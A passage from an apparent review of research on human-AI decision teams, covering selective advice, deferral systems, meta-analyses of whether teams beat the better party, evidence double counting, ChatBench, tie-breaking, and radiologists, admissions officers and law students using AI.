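That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. Noti and Chen point out that the trend is strong enough to explain the large gap in the table if it is extended to people who always receive advice. But nearly everyone in the random group would have received advice on between a fifth and a half of cases, so extending the trend to 100% goes far beyond the data. They acknowledge that their experiment can't isolate the cause.

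The random group, which saw only some of the advice, adopted it far more readily than people who always saw it, but had a lower quadratic score. Paying more attention to the advice they saw did not make up for the advice they missed.

In the later finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, occasional abstention by the AI raised acceptance of its advice only among self-rated experts. However, participants whose AI sometimes abstained had also read that selective advice was known to lead to better decisions, and that any recommendation they saw reflected high confidence. These statements may have raised acceptance as much as the abstention did.

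*When not to help* (2025) treats the timing of advice as a planning problem, in which an AI sometimes stays silent so that people will still pay attention later. Its model assumes that the advice is never wrong. If the advice were sometimes wrong, keeping people attentive could also lead them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

Seeing less advice may also keep people from learning to imitate the AI, so that they can still add judgments it lacks. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the algorithm never gave an estimate of 0%. People working alone answered 0% in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped answering 0%, while those advised by the program still did so in 11.0% of cases.

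### Advice fitted to one person

The methods so far fit advice to people in general or to one answer at a time. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) proposed fitting it to an individual's habits. They objected to Bansal and colleagues' assumption that people accept advice exactly when they should. Their system, TeamRules, records a person's decisions, self-confidence and responses to advice on practice cases. It then estimates how likely that person is to accept advice that contradicts their own decision, and gives the advice only if the chance is at least 50%.

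Contradicting an expert also takes up the expert's time. A later version of TeamRules, which Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, described, weighs this cost against the likely benefit. On a yes-or-no question where the AI disagrees with the person, let *q* be the chance that the AI is right and *p* the chance that the person accepts its answer. If the person accepts, the advice corrects a mistake with probability *q* and causes one with probability 1 − *q*. Let α be the cost of one contradiction, measured in wrong decisions. The advice is then worth giving when

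*p* × (2*q* − 1) > α.

Suppose ten contradictions are as bad as one wrong decision, so α is 0.1, and a doctor accepts contradictory advice 30% of the time. If the AI is 80% likely to be right, the expected benefit of advising is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, which is more than α, so it should advise. If it is 60% likely to be right, the benefit is 0.06, which is less than α, so it should withhold its advice. The 2022 version would have withheld its advice in both cases.

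TeamRules uses the same calculation to choose its rules, which are simple if-then statements about a case's features. It keeps the rules that most reduce the total loss for the particular person it advises. It can therefore concentrate on cases where that person is weak and open to persuasion, and learn no rules for the rest.

Wolczynski and colleagues simulated a heart specialist who diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly but was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. Such a doctor needs help mainly when diagnosing women, but rarely accepts it. TeamRules contradicted the doctor less often than an ordinary AI did, but its advice was more accurate and more confident, and it corrected more decisions. The confidence shown with the advice was each rule's accuracy on past cases, and was not deliberately exaggerated to persuade the doctor.

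Across three datasets, on heart disease, loans and staff departures, TeamRules either helped or did no harm, whereas an ordinary AI often made things worse. For example, an AI that was 78% accurate worsened the decisions of a simulated doctor who was 83% accurate, even when contradictions carried no penalty.

These tests used only simulated people, whose willingness to accept advice followed a fixed formula. Real people's habits can change while they use a system. In the 2026 finance experiment, for example, self-rated experts who always received advice came to accept less of it, so a system fitted to their early behaviour would soon have been out of date.

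### Deciding whether to involve a person

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, go further and let the AI decide some cases without a person. For each case, their system either uses the AI's answer or consults someone. If it consults someone, it also chooses how to present the AI's output, because the presentation can change the answer. It picks the option with the lowest

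expected error + cost of consulting a person.

The system learns from past decisions how each option tends to turn out. It uses the cost only in the final step, so a hospital could raise the cost on a busy day without retraining the system. But the past decisions must include enough examples of every option, including those people rarely chose.

The researchers tested the system on real responses, using 159 radiologists' assessments of 324 chest X-rays. The system could use the AI's estimate, a radiologist's estimate, or the estimate of a radiologist who had seen the AI's. The table gives linear scores on 65 test X-rays, with no penalty for consulting a radiologist.

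| Finding | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | System's choice for each X-ray | Share sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 94% |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality (around the heart) | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 | 79% |

Gao and colleagues report that choosing case by case gave gains of 0.024 and 0.025 on two X-ray findings, compared with always using a radiologist with AI, the best single option on the training data. For cardiomediastinal abnormalities, the AI alone would have achieved the same gain, so sending 79% of the X-rays to radiologists added nothing. For airspace opacity, choosing case by case beat both the AI alone and radiologists with AI, though the sample was small. With a penalty of 0.05 points per consultation, the system sent only 8% of X-rays to radiologists for airspace opacity and none for cardiomediastinal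 abnormalities.

Another of their experiments used simulated responses to house-price advice. The system could keep a person's first estimate, use either of two AI predictions, or request a revised estimate after showing the person advice. Its average error was 10.5%, compared with 13.4% for always using the better AI. It requested a revision in only 2.8% of cases. When revisions carried a high penalty, the system stopped requesting them, and its error rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing among the person's first estimate and the two AI predictions.

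## Do teams beat the better of the human and the AI alone?

In the WoofNette experiment, people who had the standard AI's advice were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. The average result across the field is the same. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

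### The meta-analysis and its effect sizes

The experiments scored performance in different ways, including accuracy, size of error and quality. To put the scores on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = (team's average score − better party's average score) ÷ standard deviation of scores × a correction for small samples.

Vaccaro and colleagues found an average g of −0.23 across 370 effect sizes. A team would have a g of about that size if it averaged 70%, the AI alone scored 72.3%, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points.

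A g of −0.23 equals 2.3 percentage points only when the standard deviation is 10 points, and the standard deviation depends partly on the experiment's design. If all participants are equally able and right 70% of the time, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points when each answers 20 questions, but about 3 points when each answers 200. A gap of 2.3 points would then be a g of about −0.2 with 20 questions and −0.7 with 200.

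| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

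Results varied far more than sampling error could explain, so the average predicts little about any one team. The result depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study that tested several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People who judged hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people who classified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it.

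Part of this pattern would appear even if people judged advice equally well in both situations. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in 40% of the disagreements where only the AI is right and in 20% of those where only the person is right. If people are 80% accurate, the AI is 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the team scores 80.8%, slightly above the better of the two. If people are 70% accurate and the AI 80%, the team scores 76.8%, more than three points below the better of the two. People who mostly keep their own answers lose little when those answers are the better ones. This can't explain the bird task, where the team scored nine points more than people alone, so those participants must have been able to tell good advice from bad.

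Explanations and confidence figures, which researchers have studied intensively, made no measurable difference to whether teams beat the better of the human and the AI alone. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions, but only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and the average gain on those tasks could be due to chance.

### Newer syntheses

In October 2026, the same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The agents found 420 eligible papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Teams again outperformed people alone (g = +0.53) but fell short of the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments narrowed that gap to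 g = −0.20.

The gap has therefore not closed with generative AI, although the difference between −0.23 and −0.35 is too uncertain to show that it has grown. The estimate also covers only a small part of the research, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so most of these studies could not show whether the AI would have done better by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI from another company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after full reading, though it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes when it checked a sample of 30 papers.

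Teams came closer to the better of the human and the AI alone, or beat it, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned parts of the work in advance, too few to establish a benefit. Both findings are correlations, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

The experiments may also underestimate what practised teams can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. A typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and was never told the right answers. Only ten of the studies included conditions with feedback.

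| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average g against the better party |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |

Explanations may help only people who can check them against results. This fits the earlier experiment with distorted photographs, in which people were told the right answer every time and came close to the best possible score. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Berger, Burton and colleagues also examined three studies that had published every answer. Participants learned to follow the better party over time, but only when something on the screen helped them tell when it was right.

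### When the person and the AI share evidence

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models why teams fall short. A person who combines their own evidence with an AI's can mistakenly count the same evidence twice or give the AI's evidence too little weight.

In the model, the person chooses between two equally likely answers. The evidence consists of cues, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, and each party knows some of them. A party's cues add up to log-odds in favour of one answer: 0 means a 50% chance, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. The person gives each party's log-odds a weight, adds them, and chooses according to whether the sum is positive or negative:

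sum = *w*_H × person's log-odds + *w*_A × AI's log-odds.

A party's capability, τ, is the amount of evidence it has. Its accuracy when working alone is Φ(√(τ ÷ 2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%.

The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. When both parties have the same capability, each should get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + λ), and the team's accuracy is then

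Φ(√(τ ÷ (1 + λ))).

Two parties who are each 76% accurate can reach 84% together if they share no cues and 79% if they share half, but they stay at 76% if they share all of them.

Someone who ignores the overlap between their cues and the AI's adds both sets of log-odds in full, which counts the shared cues twice. If the person and the AI are equally capable, this doesn't reduce accuracy, because both weights are too large by the same factor and the sum keeps its sign, but it does make the person too confident. Suppose both have log-odds of +1 and share half their cues. The correct sum is 1.33, or a 79% chance, but the person arrives at 2, or 88%.

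Double counting leads to wrong decisions when one party is weaker. Suppose a person is 76% accurate, an AI is 66% accurate, and the AI has no cues that the person lacks. The person should ignore the AI's advice. If they treat it as new evidence and give it full weight, their accuracy falls to just under 75%. In this model, that is the largest drop below their accuracy alone that double counting can cause, unless they give the AI more than full weight.

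Discounting the AI can lower the team's accuracy more. If the person and the AI are equally capable and share no cues, and the person gives the AI's log-odds a quarter of the ideal weight, the team scores 80% instead of 84%. Kong and colleagues call this weight "trust", but it describes what people do, so it is closer to reliance. A low weight can also limit the harm from double counting when a weak AI repeats what the person already knows.

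### People and chatbots on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from the ChatBench dataset (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Each worker answered some questions alone and others in conversation with either GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one. Half of the workers had to attempt a question themselves before they could ask the chatbot.

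GPT-4o outscored Llama by an average of 25 percentage points when each model answered alone. Its lead shrank to nine points when people used the models directly, and to five when people answered on their own before using them. The conversations suggest that the lead shrank because people left out parts of the question that a benchmark always includes, which held back the stronger model, and because they noticed some mistakes, of which Llama made more. A model's accuracy on a question was also a poor predictor of how well people did on it with the model's help (a correlation of about 0.45).

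Kong and colleagues analyzed 2,199 cases in which people answered first and a chatbot then recommended a definite answer. People's accuracy rose from 61.2% before the conversation to 82.4% after it. Teams with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Teams with Llama scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

People sometimes corrected the AI. GPT-4o was wrong in about 135 of its 1,160 cases, and people still gave the right final answer in 51 of those. But they gave a wrong final answer in 89 cases where GPT-4o was right.

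People gave the AI's evidence 28.5% of its ideal weight, as estimated by the model, yet they adopted GPT-4o's answer in 70% of disagreements. Both results are possible because Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by its accuracy over about 50 attempts at the same question. In 62% of cases, the AI had been right every time or wrong every time, so the ideal decision-maker often knows almost for certain whether the AI can answer the question. The workers saw only one conversation, so some of their caution was reasonable.

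The same problem affects the estimate of how much teams would gain from better-calibrated trust. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's using the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. Accepting every recommendation would have raised it by 3.3 points without using any information about the question. With Llama, the rule scored 1.4 points lower than people did. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read and judge Llama's reasoning, which the rule could not do.

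ChatBench is less informative about double counting. One method estimated the overlap between people's evidence and the AI's at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, with about 20% in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning. If these figures are right, people had little shared evidence to count twice. Another method gave 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, reversing their order. Estimates of how much of the overlap people allowed for ranged from about a third to all of it.

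### A second person instead of advice

People who don't see an AI's advice can't resist it when it is good or count shared evidence twice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which nobody sees the advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

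The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary advice in ten existing datasets, which contain about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, and recognising deepfakes and false headlines. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

People and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. In these disagreements, people who saw the AI's advice switched to it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong and their own answer was right. They could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but they mostly kept their first answer. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong.

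| Disagreements in 100 cases | Right after advice | Right after a tie-break | Right if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: 21 | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| AI wrong: 13 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | about 17.5 | 21 | 21 |

The paper's argument leaves out the last column, which weakens the case for the procedure. On these average figures, letting the AI decide every case would be as accurate as bringing in a second person. Results varied between datasets, however. The procedure beat the AI in datasets where advised people had already beaten it, and narrowed the gap in others. Where a person must approve each decision for legal or ethical reasons, the relevant comparison is with giving people AI advice, and tie-breaking was more accurate than advice.

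When the AI was wrong, tie-breaking was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The AIs were right 77% of the time, so tie-breaking's gains when they were right outweighed these losses. If the gaps stayed the same, tie-breaking would remain more accurate than advice as long as the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases. A hospital might still object if the AI's mistakes were mostly missed cancers. The results are reassuring on that point, since tie-breaking detected more true positives in all ten datasets, although it was better at recognising negatives in only half of them.

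Adding a second person also takes time. The first person and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 cases would need 122 to 149 human judgments. Berger, Analytis and colleagues did not test how well advised people would do with the same extra labour, for example if a second advised person reviewed the disputed cases. People of middling ability did 9.7 points better with a tie-breaker from the top third of performers than with advice, but 3.3 points worse with one from the bottom third. Giving the disputed cases to the best people would therefore make good use of scarce experts.

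The researchers calculated the results by pairing answers that people had given alone, so nobody in the study worked this way. In practice, someone who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may take less care, and a tie-breaker who knows that every case is disputed may judge the cases differently.

### Is complementarity sometimes impossible?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to prove when a team cannot beat its better member. (They are a different group from Guo and colleagues, who measured reliance loss in 2024.) In their model, a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question and give a confidence, which comes from a normally distributed internal signal with the same spread for both. Their results cover any rule that combines the two answers and confidences into a final answer, but not discussions in which a person and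 an AI arrive at an answer that neither had at the start.

The paper's main claim is that a team can beat the better of the human and the AI alone only when the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. If both are equally accurate and do little better than chance, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. With *K* possible answers, the paper divides the threshold by √(*K* − 1), which makes it about 0.19 for 16 categories.

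In a test on 4,000 pairings of people and AIs from ImageNet-16H, the set of distorted photographs, combining the answers beat the better party alone by an average of 4.2% below the threshold. Above it, the gain was 0.3%, which could be due to chance. These results support the general idea that combining answers helps little when both parties make the same mistakes.

The impossibility proof is less convincing. For two parties with accuracy *a*, the paper's formula reduces to

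threshold = *a*² ÷ (1 − *a*).

The formula gives 0.5 when the human and the AI are each right half the time, but 3.2 when each is right 80% of the time. A correlation can't exceed 1, so at 80% the formula rules nothing out, but the paper gives 0.8 as the threshold there. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance, and other cases are left to a longer version of the paper.

The claim also conflicts with Kong and colleagues' result for ideal weighting, which likewise assumes normally distributed evidence. In their model, two equally capable parties gain from each other unless they share all their cues. For parties who are each 76% accurate and share 90% of their cues, the gain is 0.6 percentage points. High correlation can therefore make complementarity too small to matter or detect, but does not seem to make it impossible.

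Another limit comes from not knowing how much evidence the human and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Peng and colleagues that, without data on how the two parties' judgments are related, no combination can beat both parties' calibrated predictions, except under restrictive conditions. For example, a doctor and an AI may each put the chance of a disease at 70%, when it was 50% beforehand. If their evidence is entirely separate, the combined chance is 84%. If they are relying on the same test result, it is still 70%. The team cannot tell which figure is right from the two estimates alone, but it could from a record of past cases that both have judged.

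### How much room is left for people?

As an AI gets more accurate, people have fewer of its errors to correct and lose more accuracy if they discount its advice. The table applies Kong and colleagues' formulas to someone who is 76% accurate alone and shares no cues with the AI, which is the best case for a team.

| AI alone | Team with ideal weighting | Team that gives the AI a quarter of the ideal weight |
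|---|---|---|
| 76% | 84.1% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| 95% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

With ideal weighting, the person raises accuracy by eight percentage points when the AI alone is 76% accurate, but by only 0.2 points when it is 99% accurate. With a quarter of the ideal weight, the team is less accurate than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy exceeds 84%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform human-AI teams if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

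When the person and the AI share cues, the AI alone overtakes the team at a lower level of AI accuracy. If half of the AI's cues are also the person's, and the person gives the AI full weight but ignores this overlap, the AI alone overtakes the team when its accuracy reaches about 82%. At 84%, the AI has twice as many cues as the person, so the shared half includes everything the person knows. At that accuracy and above, even ideal weighting gains nothing.

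Real people also have to find the AI's errors. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where people override it. If the AI is wrong on 23% of all cases, people need to override it in cases where errors are about twice as common as usual. If it is wrong on 5%, errors must be more than ten times as common in those cases, and a team that overrides the AI on more than 10% of all cases can't beat it, because the AI is right in most of the cases they override. People must also know the right answer where the AI fails. In Xu and colleagues' study of diverse tasks, people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

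A second person raises the limit. If two equally accurate people and an AI make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, tie-breaking beats the AI alone as long as

(person's odds of being right)² > AI's odds of being right.

Someone who is 80% accurate has 4 to 1 odds of being right, so two such people can still improve on an AI whose odds are below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. For people who are 70% accurate, the limit is 84%. Both limits are optimistic, because people also tend to find the cases that the AI gets wrong hard. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right on 71% of the disputed cases that the AI got right but on only 47% of those it got wrong.

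These limits apply when both parties answer the same question. A person can still help a very accurate AI by supplying evidence it lacks or by doing a part of the task that it does badly. Where the law or the need for accountability rules out leaving the decision to an AI, the practical comparison is between teams and people working alone, and teams outperformed people alone in both meta-analyses.

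## Do the findings hold for professionals at work?

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray is in a different position from most participants in the experiments so far. She has years of training, and she often has information about the patient that the AI lacks. She may use the same program for years, her colleagues may see how often she follows it, and a patient may hold her responsible for a mistake. She seldom learns for certain whether a diagnosis was right, and in some professions, such as college admissions, there is no right answer.

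### Radiologists with an AI that beat most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first appeared in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read old chest X-rays with and without an AI's help. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each possible finding, such as a cloudy area in the lungs. For some patients, the radiologists also saw the clinical history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

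On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its probabilities and a radiologist's own would have scored 0.88. But radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities were no more accurate on average than those who did not, even though seeing them brought their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' opinion.

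The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists were more accurate with AI advice than without it when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure and gave a probability in the middle of the range.

The radiologists also did worse with the AI on cases where, working alone, they had been confident that a finding was absent. The WoofNette weights are based on the assumption that confident people ignore advice, but the AI's advice apparently changed these radiologists' minds. This result is less reliable than the one about the AI's certainty, because even without advice, a second reading tends to be less extreme than a very confident first one.

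### Why an unsure AI did harm

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist adds up evidence in log-odds:

log-odds with advice = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without advice.

The AI's evidence is the log-odds of the probability it gives for a finding minus the log-odds of the finding's prevalence. A radiologist who combined this evidence correctly with their own reading would give both a weight of 1, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their reading did not already contain. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight and treated it as entirely separate from their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

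Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a certain finding. A radiologist puts the chance at 10% for one patient, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure means the finding is probably absent, but it is three times the usual rate, so the radiologist treats it as new evidence for the finding. The formula gives a final estimate of 17%, though about 2.6 points of the increase come from the weight of 0.88, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. But the AI's 30% may reflect a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed. In that case the advice adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

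Underweighting the AI's advice could not alone have made the radiologists worse, because it would still have moved them in the right direction, though not far enough. The harm comes from treating evidence they had in common with the AI as new, the double counting that Kong and colleagues modelled.

The estimated weight of 0.26 rises to 0.53 if the model assumes that radiologists allow for the evidence they share with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the first model because it fits the data better and reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions, but both models show that radiologists underweight the AI's advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a laboratory study, also found underweighting when the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability, so the error isn't limited to radiologists or to percentages.

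But underweighting an AI's advice on average doesn't protect people from its mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably improved accuracy, so these gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones. Still, experience reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

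### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists in the X-ray experiment did better with the AI. That alone doesn't prove that they differ in how well they use it, because about half would improve by chance if the AI had no effect. Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for real differences among 140 of them. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, a senior author of that study, as saying that "some are helped while others are hurt". But Yu and colleagues could not use radiologists' experience or unaided accuracy to reliably predict who would benefit.

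Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists on 15 findings and added a measure of calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and overall accuracy. Average accuracy on this broader set rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate without the AI gained 0.69 points more than equally calibrated colleagues, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues.

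This fits the laboratory finding by Ma and colleagues that people use advice better when their self-confidence is calibrated. The support is modest because the link with calibration could have been due to chance when Martin instead compared confidence with accuracy among answers of similar confidence, as Ma and colleagues had.

### Five years of use in a hospital system

No patient's treatment depended on the answers in the X-ray experiment, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed real diagnoses. Starting in 2019, a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The study covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists.

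Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's all-clears and 84% of its alarms. Radiologists who were always right might show a similar gap, so it isn't clear evidence of a reluctance to believe alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite figures showing that such systems detect, on average, 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without clots. If one scan in ten showed a clot, an AI with those averages would be right in more than 98% of its all-clears but only 41% of its alarms. The study also has no diagnoses made without the AI, so we can't tell from the agreement rates how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind.

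Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alarms in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stabilised. They may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Self-rated experts in the 2026 finance experiment instead rejected more of the AI's advice as the session went on, so a single session may be a poor guide to what people do over years.

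Radiologists still differed widely after five years. Some rejected half of the alarms and others almost none, and experience did not explain the difference. Cursor records suggest that people disagree with an AI for different reasons. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of alarms, while those who did so much less often and those who did so much more often both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who used the cursor this way least bypassed the AI, while those who used it this way most examined its alarms closely.

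Later scans are a partial check on who was right. In some cases where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had found none, the patient had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the later scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have removed the clot.

### Decisions with no right answer

Admissions officers at a selective US university choose a whole class of students with several aims in mind, so nobody can mark their decisions right or wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured only whether an algorithm's score changed the outcome. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, the researchers built two models that were about equally good at predicting admission but were trained on slightly different past data. Each model scored applicants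 from 1 to 10, and the two gave different scores to more than 70% of them. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to get in when officers saw the higher of the two scores, even when the scores were far apart. The "uncertainty" in the paper's title refers to this disagreement between models. Officers saw only one score and nothing about the other, so the experiment did not test whether telling experts about uncertainty affects their decisions.

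Lee and colleagues conclude that officers treat the score as one input among many. That protects applicants from an arbitrary choice of model. But officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same result. The university also offered the scores mainly for deciding which applications to read early, which is a weaker prompt than a recommendation to admit or reject.

Other professionals have responded more to algorithmic advice. According to Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but remained lenient towards young defendants and used the scores less over time. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. So letting professionals overrule an algorithm can add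 bias as well as remove errors.

### Information the AI lacks

People have more reason to overrule an AI when they have information it lacks. In many laboratory tasks, the person and the AI are given the same photograph or list of facts, so these tasks may understate what people can add. In the X-ray experiment, clinical history made radiologists more accurate but did not make the AI's advice more useful to them.

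Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (*Discretion in the Loop*, 2025) looked for private information in records from a trial of college advising that began in 2016. Software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and five advisers held 5,269 meetings with them and others in the programme. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that were missing from the software's data. For five of the 20 kinds of help, whom the advisers chose to help was related to how students later did, even among students who looked alike in the software's data. The researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used private information to target two out of three interventions. They stress that this pattern is necessary for expert targeting but does not prove it.

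A study of a child-welfare hotline provides more direct evidence that professionals can recognise bad advice. Lee and colleagues describe this 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the software had displayed it incorrectly. They overrode such scores even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. This is discrimination between good and bad advice, as the research uses the term, in real decisions about children.

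### Checking court cases with cited evidence

Professionals can also recognise bad advice when the AI makes it easy to check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using debt cases from Los Angeles. If the defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, the court can rule against them by default, but staff must first check that the court papers meet legal requirements. The researchers' assistant, built on the language model GPT-4.1, recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the supporting passages from those papers.

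The reviewers were 66 law students with 80 minutes of training. On seven requirements, students with the AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most papers were in order. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the AI 93% and assisted students 94%. Someone who approved everything would also have scored about 94% while missing every defect. The assistant helped mainly by reducing wrongful rejections. The published rates imply that students wrongly rejected about 145 valid requirements without it and 77 with it, and found 67 of 89 defects without it and 75 with it.

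Assisted students were more accurate than the AI on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, a difference that could be due to chance. Court staff have more experience with such cases than the students, but they spend about four minutes on each, while the students could take ten. People with less time may check fewer quotations and miss more of the AI's mistakes.

### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

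An employee may also worry about how it looks to follow an AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to sort images with AI advice. An evaluator would help choose 30% of them for a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

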